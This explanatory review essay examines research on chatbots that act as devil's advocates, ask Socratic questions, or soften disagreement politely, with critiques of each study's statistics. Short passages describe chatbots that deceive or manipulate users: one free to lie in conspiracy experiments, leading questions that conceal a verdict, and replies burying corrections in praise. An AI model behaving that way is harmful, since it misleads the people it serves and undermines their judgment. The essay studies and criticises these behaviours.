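The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. In her first test, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Every participant favoured a low sum and saw two other members agree. In some groups the fourth member argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had scripted the messages, so both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments.

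When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for the position they already held. The devil's advocate seems to have given them practice in defending it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether people take a devil's advocate more seriously when they know she believes the position she has to argue. Groups discussed a management problem and then suggested solutions, and the dissenter again followed the same script in every version. People came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only when nobody had asked the dissenter to dissent. An assigned advocate didn't have this effect, even when everyone knew she believed her position.

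Nemeth explains in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". No argument will change the mind of someone playing a part, and they give you little reason to wonder whether you are wrong. She prefers the approach of an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing out why the choice is a mistake. They have to build the opposing case themselves and answer questions about it.

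*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real differences of opinion among members were better at preventing this than the devil's-advocate technique.

Assigned dissent may still be useful. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, not correct decisions, and a devil's advocate may be worse than a sincere dissenter but better than no dissenter. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Schwenk's 1990 summary of research, in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

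A chatbot told to object is like Nemeth's role-player. It would argue the opposite if its instructions changed, so users who know this have little reason to treat its objections as a considered opinion. Hiding the instructions would only mislead users about what the objections mean. But a chatbot has one advantage over a human advocate, who may worry about being disliked for criticising colleagues. The first researchers to try a chatbot in this role hoped it could spare everyone in the group that risk.

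### Arguing against an AI's advice

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 350 people predict, mostly in groups of three, whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person read a defendant's profile and made a prediction, then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp. The group discussed the case by text, everyone gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the group's decision. Each group judged eight defendants.

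The researchers deliberately made RiskComp a flawed adviser by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes from its training data. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. A good devil's advocate would have helped groups notice where RiskComp failed.

The advocate ran on GPT-3.5 and came in four versions. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority, and was either fixed or interactive. The fixed versions posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing more. The interactive versions followed the discussion and replied only when someone argued for the prediction they opposed. Other groups had no advocate.

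Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations compared with having no advocate (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, *p* = 0.047), or roughly half a case out of eight. Chiang and colleagues made 12 comparisons, testing four advocates against the control on accuracy, reliance on RiskComp when it was right, and reliance on it when it was wrong. If the advocates had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant nearly half the time, so the experiment is worth repeating. The researchers write only of a "potential" to promote appropriate reliance in their abstract, but state without qualification in their conclusion that this advocate improved both reliance and accuracy.

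The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had trained on. On unfamiliar cases, where RiskComp's advice was worst, both interactive advocates seemed to make groups follow wrong predictions less often, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The advocate had access to the predictions but no information about the gap in RiskComp's training data. It could ask whether the AI was biased, as one fixed version did, but it couldn't tell the group which predictions to distrust. The fixed advocate that opposed RiskComp may have made groups more willing to follow RiskComp's advice when it was right (*p* = 0.062).

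The versions that opposed the group's majority, which are closer to a chatbot that disagrees with its user, had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments weren't convincing enough, or that being challenged lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp, perhaps because people find it easier to discuss a machine's mistakes than their own.

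Participants in the groups that decided best, whose interactive advocate opposed RiskComp, gave their own performance the lowest average rating of any condition. They also rated their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did, at 3.82 compared with 4.41 on a five-point scale. They had written about 200 more words per group, and the constant argument may have made them doubt one another as well as the AI. The other workload measures, including effort and frustration, didn't differ significantly between conditions.

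People judged the advocate itself more favorably. They found the interactive versions more collaborative and of higher quality than the fixed ones, but no more satisfying. Some members said in the chat that it asked interesting questions. But it repeated itself and asked about facts that weren't in the profile, and one participant proposed to "Let the devil dance by its own". Another, told to look beyond a man's 19 earlier crimes, said there was "no time to rethink". These ratings come only from people who stayed to the end, and Chiang and colleagues didn't find out why others dropped out.

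### One junior member and three seniors

An advocate might also help by making it easier for someone else to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 Koreans into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior earned a bonus. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice, and the junior's favoured a bold one. Each group chose an employee to promote and a company to hire, once with an advocate and once without. The advocate ran on GPT-4o and added a gentle counterargument about every eight messages.

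With the advocate, average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Both juniors and seniors were significantly more satisfied, but the juniors gained more. Their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96, while the seniors' rose from 5.72 to 6.19. One junior explained, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion".

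Psychological safety (the feeling that one can speak up without being punished) and workload did not change significantly for either group. The paper's conclusion nevertheless mentions "promising outcomes in psychological safety" for minority members and treats the increase in workload as real. The results don't support either claim. With just 12 juniors, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in either measure, which is a reason for more research.

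The results also don't show that the groups decided better, because the tasks had no correct answer and people can be satisfied with a poor choice. Seniors described the advocate's influence as short-lived. One said it had been "kind of like a trigger" at first, but reported increasingly ignoring it.

### An advocate that speaks for the junior

A chatbot could voice disagreement for junior members who are afraid to do it themselves. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed a devil's advocate that receives private messages from the junior member, rewords them and posts them as its own opinion. When no message is waiting, it posts its own counterargument, so that its posts don't reveal that someone in the group disagrees. They warn that amplifying a minority's opinions without checking them could introduce new biases.

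A later manuscript, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tests this design with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group held two discussions, one of them without AI. In the other, half the groups had the ordinary advocate and half had the one that relayed the junior member's messages. Only the junior member knew about the relay. The ordinary advocate's results match those from the 48-person study so closely that they apparently come from the same groups, so they shouldn't be counted as a replication.

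| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | Ordinary advocate | Advocate relaying the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the decision process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Relaying juniors' opinions through the AI advocate made them feel less safe, though it was meant to protect them. Seniors' ratings barely changed, so a survey of managers alone would have missed the harm. Interviews suggest that juniors felt less safe because they watched the group dismiss opinions they knew were their own, which didn't happen when the group ignored the ordinary advocate. Seniors dismissed the relayed messages because they came from a machine ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it").

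This result fits Nemeth's second experiment surprisingly well. A member of the group sincerely held the relayed objections, but the seniors heard them as the output of a program built to object. Sincere dissent may have much less effect if listeners don't know it is sincere. Some seniors also noticed that the advocate's position shifted with the group's consensus, much as students had complained about the chatbot that opposed their views on economic growth.

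According to the manuscript's abstract, the relay increased minority participation, but juniors didn't send more messages with it. They typed more, averaging about 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but the differences between conditions weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Groups chose the seniors' preferred option 80% of the time. One junior concluded that if the AI changed neither the pressure nor the seniors' minds, they might as well decide without it.

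### One person and an advocate

Most people use a chatbot alone, with no colleagues to take up its objections. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), Ma, Zhang and colleagues asked 140 people to sort 20 short news stories into business, entertainment or politics. Participants sorted each story, received help from an AI and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about either 90% or 65% of the stories, and participants knew which. Without help, people sort about 80% correctly.

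The help took three forms. A recommender named the category it rated most likely and highlighted words for and against it. An analyzer showed the evidence for and against every category and marked two as plausible. A devil's advocate showed only the evidence against the user's choice and suggested one alternative, even when the AI's own prediction matched that choice.

People using the more accurate AI scored highest with the recommender, and significantly higher than with the advocate. But anyone who copied every recommendation would have scored 90%, so the recommender may not have improved their judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* argues more generally that following a good system on everything is compliance, which doesn't require telling its right advice from its wrong advice. With the less accurate AI, copying would have lowered most people's scores. People using it scored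 highest with the analyzer, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the advocate.

Ma and colleagues also counted mistakes separately for stories the AI had got right and wrong. They report that the advocate reduced over-reliance (mistakes where the AI was wrong) and increased under-reliance (mistakes where it was right). There is little evidence of reduced over-reliance for the more accurate AI, because it was wrong about only two of the 20 stories. "Reliance" is also a loose term here, because the advocate never told people which category the AI had chosen. The experiment shows more directly that people criticised on every answer made fewer mistakes on some stories and more on others, and did no better overall.

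People were reluctant to continue working with the advocate whether or not the AI was accurate. When it was accurate, they also trusted the advocate less than the recommender or the analyzer, and found it more mentally demanding than the analyzer. Each of the six groups had only a little over 20 people, so the exact ranking could change in a larger study. Still, the analyzer also showed people evidence against their choice, alongside the evidence for it, and they liked it better than the advocate.

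Newer work studies the same question in harder decisions. In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) propose to compare an AI that recommends with one that challenges managers' assumptions. They expect the challenger to improve complex decisions by making managers work through more information, though this would take more mental effort. A related project, *Shaping The Tool Or Shaping The Mind* (2026), adds a third kind of assistant, which offers an alternative plan and then tries to combine it with the user's. The project also tests whether training users works as well as changing the tool. These comparisons should be more informative than those based on sorting news, because an objection to a business plan can raise a risk the manager had never considered.

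### Why constant objection carries no information

A devil's advocate's objection is evidence of a mistake only if the advocate is more likely to object to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose someone sorts 20 stories and gets 16 right. If the advocate objects to all 20 answers, the chance that a given answer is wrong is one in five both before and after the objection. Objecting less often doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the advocate objected to half the answers at random, it would criticise about eight right answers and two wrong ones, and the chance of a mistake after an objection would still be one in five.

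Such objections can easily do harm. If they persuade the user a quarter of the time, regardless of merit, she will give up four right answers and one wrong one. She ends with at most 17 − 4 = 13 right, down from 16. More generally, let *p* be the share of her first answers that are right, *r* the rate at which she abandons right answers and *w* the rate at which she abandons wrong ones. Even if she always replaces a wrong answer with the right one, the advocate helps only when

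(1 − *p*)*w* > *pr*.

A user whose answers are right 80% of the time benefits from being challenged only if she abandons wrong answers more than four times as readily as right ones. If she is right half the time, she only has to be slightly more willing to abandon the wrong ones. This may partly explain why opposing RiskComp worked at all. Given the mix of defendants, RiskComp was right about 56% of the time, so an advocate that always opposed it defended the correct answer in about 44% of cases. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, the same advocate would nearly always defend the wrong answer.

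Whether the advocate helps therefore depends on the reasons it gives. If a user answers "entertainment" and it objects by highlighting "shares" and "quarterly profit", she has learned something. If it can only highlight "Tuesday", she can safely keep her answer. But she has to tell good reasons from bad, which is hardest on the subjects where she most needs help. Capable language models make this harder still, because they can argue fluently against almost anything. In the conspiracy experiments, a chatbot that was free to lie moved undecided people about as far towards a theory when arguing for it as away from it when arguing against it.

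Nemeth argues that dissent makes people search more widely and consider more alternatives, even when the dissenter is wrong. On that view, the advocate's job is to make users think, and users make the judgment themselves. The longer discussions about RiskComp give this some support. But in Nemeth's own experiments, an assigned advocate didn't have this effect. People who expect an objection every time can also learn to skip it, as some of the seniors did, and they will then miss the important objections too.

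Ma and colleagues suggest using a devil's advocate for high-risk decisions, where following wrong advice is especially harmful, but high stakes alone don't justify one. Suppose a bank officer is about to approve 20 loans, of which 16 are sound and four will default. Rejecting a sound loan costs the bank $1,000, and approving a bad one costs $10,000. If an advocate talks her out of four sound loans and one bad one, the bank loses $4,000 and saves $10,000, so the advocate appears to have made it $6,000. But rejecting all 20 loans would have made it $24,000. If the advocate's objections don't help her tell bad loans from sound ones, the bank would do better to change its lending rule.

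## Does asking questions work better than stating disagreement?

A devil's advocate tells people why they may be wrong, and they can defend themselves or stop listening. A chatbot can instead use Socratic questioning, asking people about their beliefs so that they find the faults themselves. Experiments suggest that questions can help people spot bad reasoning. But questions take time, and people who want to get something done tend to find direct help more useful.

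### One flawed argument and three replies

Suppose someone argues that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike, a shooting game. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!* takes this argument from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A chatbot could point out the argument's flaw in three ways.

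| Type of reply | Example | What is left for the user to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "That argument is invalid." | Decide whether to believe the chatbot |
| Explanation | "That argument is invalid, because one violent player tells us little about players in general." | Follow the reasoning and decide whether it is right |
| Question | "If one player was violent, does it follow that other players will be?" | Answer the question and apply the answer to the argument |

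The question doesn't contradict the user. If she answers "of course not", she has found the flaw herself and can drop the argument without giving in to a chatbot. She can also correct a misunderstanding if, for example, she meant only that games make violence somewhat more likely. That claim is more reasonable, although a single stabbing doesn't support it either.

Finding the flaw may also help her understand it. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) cites research on the self-explanation effect, in which learners who explain material to themselves understand it better than those who only receive explanations.

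Asking questions works only if the user can answer them. Most people already know that few gamers stab anyone, but questions are unlikely to lead a beginner to discover overfitting if they have never heard of it. In the conspiracy experiments, a chatbot instructed to use no facts or reasoning lost about two-thirds of its effect. Questions should therefore work best when the user knows the relevant facts but hasn't thought them through, as in a quarrel. When the user lacks a fact, the chatbot should usually supply it.

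Developers also have models rephrase a user's statement as a question before answering it, but this is meant to make the model less agreeable rather than to make the user think.

### Questions helped people notice flawed arguments

Researchers who study chatbots that ask questions usually cite an MIT experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023). In it, 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion followed from the reasons given. The experiment compared questions from an AI with explanations from an AI and with no feedback.

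People recognised logically flawed statements significantly more often when the AI asked questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. According to rough figures in Business Digest, half of the participants thought the video-game argument was logical when they saw it as a statement, while 70% spotted the flaw when the AI turned it into a question. If everyone who rejected the statement understood its flaw, the question helped about one person in five.

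The study had 210 participants, according to MIT Media Lab's project page *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. The reported gain is for flawed statements, and neither the project page nor the paper's abstract mentions a gain for valid ones. So the questions may have made people more suspicious of every argument without making them better at telling valid arguments from flawed ones.

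According to the project page, the questions also made people want more information before deciding. This is a sensible reaction to a weak argument, but it doesn't show whether people trusted the AI more or less. Someone might look for another source because they doubt the chatbot or because its question interests them.

Real AI systems make mistakes, unlike the one in the experiment, which was always correct. Hugenroth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the MIT experiment, built a writing tool that questions people about weak arguments in their essays. In their tests, the model behind it judged the logic correctly in 87 of 100 short examples. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that finds fallacies in online comments and generates questions about them. Its average accuracy was 84%.

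Even at those rates, an AI can ask many misplaced questions. Suppose it checks 100 arguments, of which 20 are flawed, and judges 87% of each kind correctly. If it asks about every argument it considers flawed, it will question about 17 flawed arguments and 10 sound ones, so more than a third of its questions will be about flaws that don't exist. It will also say nothing about the other three flawed arguments. One possible side effect discussed in *Iffy-Or-Not* is the implied truth effect, where people take the absence of a warning as a sign that a claim is true.

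The MIT participants were also judging other people's arguments. Many probably had opinions on these divisive subjects, but none had to admit that their own reasoning was bad. Avoiding contradiction should matter most when people are defending themselves, so the experiment may understate how much questions help someone discussing her own plans, although she may also be better at evading them.

### Questions before accepting an AI's work

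A question can also challenge a user's willingness to accept an AI's output. A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes users think before they can accept it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such steps with 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each person reviewed five pieces of writing by GPT-4o, such as a news summary and an analysis of product reviews, along with the plan the AI had followed for each. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans, and the drafts written from those plans repeated it.

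Before giving their final assessment, one group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in taking it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers checked whether that feedback correctly identified a planted error or the lack of one.

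People who had considered the AI's assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who had considered what might change accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the results don't show that asking a question was better than asking none. Answering both kinds of question gave no clear advantage either.

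A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, may have predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. As published, it shows that the odds of accurate feedback in the group asked about assumptions were less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45, *p* = 0.002). But it also exactly reverses the unadjusted order of the four groups, and shows people doing better on flawed drafts, where the unadjusted results show them doing worse. Predicting mistakes would explain both reversals, and would mean that the question about assumptions more than halved the odds of a mistake. Until someone checks this, the abstract's statement that this question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is well supported only as a comparison with the other question.

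The researchers also measured how often people changed their rating of how ready the draft was, which they treat as a sign that trust had changed. People changed their rating more often after considering the assumptions than after clicking "Proceed", but the difference was no longer significant in the adjusted analysis. The ratings measure behaviour rather than stated trust, and changing one is useful only if the first rating was wrong.

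Participants were poor judges of which questions helped. They found the two kinds most helpful together, but the combination did not produce measurably better feedback than either kind alone. The four groups, including the one that answered no questions, did not differ significantly in how much they said the review had made them think critically.

In a separate set of interviews, 12 people tried both kinds of question and the version without any. Asked what they would want in everyday AI tools, five chose the question about assumptions, three chose the one about changes, two wanted both and two wanted neither. The two who wanted neither said the questions interfered with how they worked and that they already read AI output critically. It is encouraging that ten of the 12 would keep some kind of question, but they were choosing after a paid hour with an interviewer and might feel differently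 when they are busy.

### Direct help produced better work in less time

*LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with direct suggestions as ways of giving feedback. Twenty graduate students in computing invented mathematical problems about simple situations, such as nine friends shaking hands at a party. After each attempt, GPT-4o gave feedback and the student revised the problem.

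For one situation, the feedback was two questions that pointed to something the student might reconsider, and for the other it was two rewritten versions of the student's problem. Each student did three problems with each kind of help, and the researchers varied the order and which situation went with which kind. A rater who didn't know which help the student had received scored each problem for accuracy, clarity, difficulty and novelty.

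| Outcome | Rewritten versions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality before revision (0 to 8) | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| Quality after revision (0 to 8) | 4.08 | 2.72 |
| Average gain | 1.95 | 0.72 |
| Practical usability (1 to 7) | 5.51 | 4.76 |
| How interesting it was to use (1 to 7) | 4.99 | 4.62 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 42.3 | 49.8 |

Fourteen of the 20 students improved their problems more with the rewritten versions, and five did better with questions. Students also found the rewritten versions more practical. The differences in interest and workload were not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that students found the questions boring or exhausting.

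Revising took an estimated 2.03 times as long with questions as with direct feedback (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.26). The gains were also smaller, so questions produced less than a fifth as much improvement per minute. One student said the direct feedback was "easier to act on" but the questions "made me think more".

The comparison of quality favours direct help because students could copy or adapt what GPT-4o had written, as Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge. Direct help's significant advantages were in clarity and novelty, which ready-made wording could easily improve. The scores therefore partly measure how well GPT-4o writes mathematical problems. The researchers didn't test how well the students could write the next problem alone, which a teacher would want to know. They also had no group that revised without help, so some or all of the gain with questions might have come from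 taking a second look.

For someone who just needs a good problem for tomorrow's class, this doesn't matter. The rewritten versions gave students better problems, sooner.

### Do people learn more from questions?

The case for asking questions is stronger if people learn something they can use later without the AI. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people, most of them students, used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered a question that a researcher graded.

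People who used a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. People learned the most with a chatbot that offered hints and nudged them towards the next step, and they weren't proportionally more frustrated. Another version asked people to explain its answers in their own words. This took more mental effort, but it brought how much people thought they understood closest to how much they actually understood.

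This is good evidence that making people do some of the thinking can improve their judgment of their own knowledge. It doesn't isolate the effect of questions, because the chatbot that taught people most also broke the problem into steps and could eventually reveal the solution. The tests came straight after each task, so it isn't clear how much people remembered later.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks and measured how well they could detect fake news before getting the AI's help. The conversations did not build lasting discernment overall, but people did better on this measure if the AI had used guiding questions (*r* = 0.46) and worse if it had given away the answer at the start (*r* = −0.31). The first correlation is fairly strong, but questions may not have been the cause. People who are already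 good at spotting fake news might respond in ways that lead the chatbot to ask more questions, while those who struggle might get the answer straight away.

To learn from a question, people also have to use their answers. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) gave 65 secondary-school students in Switzerland either a questioning chatbot called MAIKE or a general educational chatbot to help them write an essay. Neither chatbot was allowed to write the essay. MAIKE looked for weak arguments, questioned the student about one at a time, and then asked how the student would revise the essay.

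About 40% of the students improved their essay scores. Students using MAIKE devoted 56% of their dialogue to ideas, compared with 44% for those using the other chatbot. Scores tended to rise more when students used ideas from the conversation in their revisions. The researchers describe the study as exploratory, but it suggests that a student can have a thoughtful conversation with a chatbot without changing their essay much.

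### Who is willing to answer?

People's reactions seem to depend largely on whether they want to work something out themselves or have it done for them. In a small pilot by Hugenroth and colleagues, four people discussed their essays with a chatbot that asked questions. One liked that it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". The participants had chosen their own topics and presumably wanted to improve their arguments. The mathematics students were solving problems about handshakes and small change, so they had less reason to enjoy the extra thinking.

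Questions become irritating when they seem unnecessary. Someone in the same pilot complained that the chatbot had asked about a point the essay answered in the next few sentences. In the interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, one person called the question about assumptions "more annoying than helpful", and others disliked it when the AI's reasoning was already clear to them. These comments come from a handful of people, but they suggest that a chatbot could easily improve by checking whether the user has already answered a question before asking it.

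Specific questions also seem more useful than general ones. "Is this claim well supported?" could apply to any essay, and the writer can say yes without thinking. Hugenroth and colleagues designed their chatbot to name the claim and the reason given for it, then ask how the reason supports the claim. In an example invented by MAIKE's designers, a student writes that getting the right answer means we have learned. The chatbot asks how a right answer shows this, and the student realises that he might have copied the answer. Such a question seems harder to dismiss than a general one.

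Answering questions is worth the extra time only if users would otherwise miss enough errors. Suppose an office worker reviews 20 AI drafts a day and spends three minutes answering a question about each, or an hour in total. Two of the drafts each contain a serious error that would take two hours to fix later, and the questions raise her chance of catching each error by 20 percentage points. On average, the questions save her 48 minutes of repairs, less than the hour she spends answering them. If four of the drafts had errors, the questions would save her 96 minutes. She would save more time overall if the chatbot asked only about the drafts most likely to be wrong.

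People who are learning may not see the extra time as a drawback, because the effort can be part of what they came for. But they have to see it that way while they are making the effort. In the study by Eleftheriou and colleagues, people with the standard chatbot felt they had understood the material well, so they had little reason to look for a slower one.

### When a question hides a verdict

A chatbot can use questions to lead people to a conclusion it has already reached. Hugenroth and colleagues built a chatbot that starts with a list of logical flaws the AI has found in an essay. It is instructed not to reveal them, and it adds a reminder to the text only after the writer has identified the problem. MAIKE also keeps its diagnosis from the student. Favero and colleagues argue that this leaves responsibility for the reasoning with the student.

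Asking questions with an answer already in mind is normal in teaching. Students expect it, and an essay is low-stakes enough for them to practise on. Someone asking a general chatbot about her marriage may instead assume its questions are open-minded. If the chatbot has already concluded that she is at fault, and asks only about things she did wrong, it is arguing against her without telling her.

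An argument put as a question is harder to resist than one stated openly. If the chatbot says "Your sister is jealous of you", the user can ask how it could possibly know. If it asks "Could your sister be jealous of you?", it suggests the same idea without having to defend it. Misleading questions from a person or a chatbot can even change what people remember of an event. Questions are attractive because they let users feel they reached a conclusion themselves, but that feeling may also make users hold a wrong conclusion more firmly.

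A question such as "What did your sister say when you forgot?" is safer because the chatbot doesn't know the answer and could learn something from it. One test of a fair question is whether the chatbot would still ask it if it believed the opposite. It could ask what the sister said whether it blamed her or the user, but it would be unlikely to suggest that she was jealous if it thought she had good reason to be angry.

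When the chatbot has a view, it can say so and still let the user do some of the reasoning: "I think there's a gap between your second and third points. Do you want to look for it, or shall I explain?" The user knows that the chatbot disagrees and can choose how to find out why. This openness may not make the chatbot much less persuasive, since telling people in the conspiracy experiments that the chatbot would try to change their minds did not significantly weaken its effect. But that chatbot mostly gave facts, and questions might lose more of their effect when people know where they lead.

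Rewording an objection as a question to be polite is different from asking a question that helps the user find the problem. "Might it be worth checking the rent?" still contains the objection, so it leaves the user little to discover.

### People who need an answer

If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and the chatbot knows the combination is dangerous, it should say so at once rather than lead them to that conclusion through questions. It may need to ask about the dose or the person's age, but only to give a better answer. It should also be direct in less urgent cases where the user has overlooked a fact. If a city bans food trucks from the street where someone plans to park one, the chatbot should tell her about the ban rather than ask, "Have you thought about permits?"

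Even people who want to learn may need a way to stop the questions. One student interviewed by Eleftheriou and colleagues wanted the option of seeing the answer, "but not from the beginning". The researchers gave their guided-hints chatbot a button for this, which became available after the student had made some attempt. MAIKE never gives answers, but it can simplify a question, and it moves on after five exchanges. A chatbot that did neither could leave a confused user answering variations of the same question until she gave up.

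A chatbot can also combine the two approaches by telling the user something she doesn't know and asking for information only she has. In the challenging reply to the woman with the food truck, the chatbot pointed out that her friends eat for free, then asked how long her savings would last. Sharmin and colleagues propose testing a similar mixture, in which the chatbot asks questions at some stages of a task and makes concrete suggestions at others, depending on what the person needs.

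## Can a respectful manner offset the cost of disagreeing?

People may distrust a chatbot that challenges them because they dislike being contradicted, or because it sounds rude. If rudeness is the problem, a chatbot could regain their trust by changing its tone without changing what it says. Experiments give this idea limited support. Courtesy makes harsh criticism much more welcome, but commercial chatbots are already courteous, and extra courtesy seems to help them little. It also carries risks, because users can miss a correction surrounded by praise, and some models have made more mistakes after being trained to sound warm.

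### Why a correction can feel like an insult

The sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" to mean the good image of themselves that people try to keep up in front of others. In 1987, the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based a theory of politeness on this idea. Criticism threatens the listener's face, so speakers look for ways to soften it. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) lists the theory's four options: say it bluntly, say it while showing approval of the listener, say it while imposing as little as possible, or only hint at it. The choice depends on who has more power, how well the two people know each other and how much the speaker is asking.

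Contradiction itself threatens a listener's self-image, because it suggests that they got something wrong. According to research reviewed in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), speakers in various cultures tend to avoid contradicting people openly. They even soften their disagreement with robots, which have no self-image to protect.

### One correction in four versions

Suppose a shopkeeper tells a chatbot that her sales fell by 50% last year and rose by 50% this year, so she is back where she started. She is wrong, because sales that started at $200,000 would have fallen to $100,000 and then risen to only $150,000. The chatbot could correct her in several ways.

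| Manner | Reply | What happens to the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, you aren't. The rise started from a smaller amount, so you're still a quarter below where you began." | It is clear and complete. |
| Hedged | "It might be worth checking whether sales have fully recovered, as percentages can be a bit misleading." | The error and the reason for it are both missing. |
| Acknowledging | "It's natural to expect the two to cancel out, and this year's growth is real. But the rise started from a smaller amount, so you're still a quarter below where you began." | It is clear and complete. |
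| Buried in praise | "What a comeback! Growing 50% in a year takes real talent. The totals may not quite match yet, but you're clearly back on track!" | The reply ends by endorsing the mistake. |

The acknowledging reply includes all of the blunt correction and adds two true statements. It tells the shopkeeper that the mistake is easy to make, which spares her embarrassment without suggesting that she was right. If she reads the last reply quickly, its praise will leave her more confident that her sales have recovered.

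Hedging changes the content of a disagreement as well as its manner, so a hedge is honest only when the chatbot has reason to be unsure. "I think you may still be below where you began" would keep the correction but express doubt about simple arithmetic. The same hedge would be accurate in a discussion of a quarrel if the chatbot had heard only one side.

### Experiments that change only the manner

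To measure the effect of manner, researchers have to keep the disagreement the same and vary only how the chatbot expresses it. Few have done this, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers took posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose replies, written by human commenters and language models, that told the poster they were in the wrong. Models then rewrote each reply to sound more receptive by acknowledging the poster's view, stressing points of agreement, hedging and using more positive phrasing. The rewrites kept the verdict and were about as long as the originals.

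Two hundred people each compared original replies with their rewrites for five posts. On a seven-point quality scale, they rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals, but the rewrites of a model's replies only 0.13 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24). Most of the difference is probably because Reddit comments can be harsh or contain little beyond a verdict, whereas chatbots are usually civil already. A company therefore can't expect ratings to rise much if it makes an already polite chatbot more polite.

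Participants also thought the posters would be more likely to listen to the receptive replies, and would rather have taken their own problems to whoever wrote them. This held even among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so they weren't just siding with the poster. But nobody had criticised the participants themselves, and an observer may admire a tactful reply that the person receiving it would resent.

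Automated tests can also score respectful disagreement as flattery. Isley and colleagues scored the human comments before and after rewriting on four common measures of sycophancy, such as whether a reply validates the user. The rewrites scored as considerably more sycophantic, although 97.9% of them kept the original verdict. A company that trained its chatbot to do well on such measures could therefore remove courtesy along with flattery. Courtesy is still a reasonable warning sign, though, because simply telling a model to be more receptive could also make it side with the user more often. The researchers largely avoided this by having the model form its judgment before working on its manner.

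Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured how people feel when a chatbot disagrees with them. They asked 158 people to imagine planning to do something against good advice, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure, and to tell a chatbot about the plan. A direct chatbot told them what not to do and what to do instead. A polite one used phrases such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered". A third revealed its disapproval through hesitations and then corrected itself.

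| Average rating (1 to 7) | Direct | Polite | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Feeling that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |

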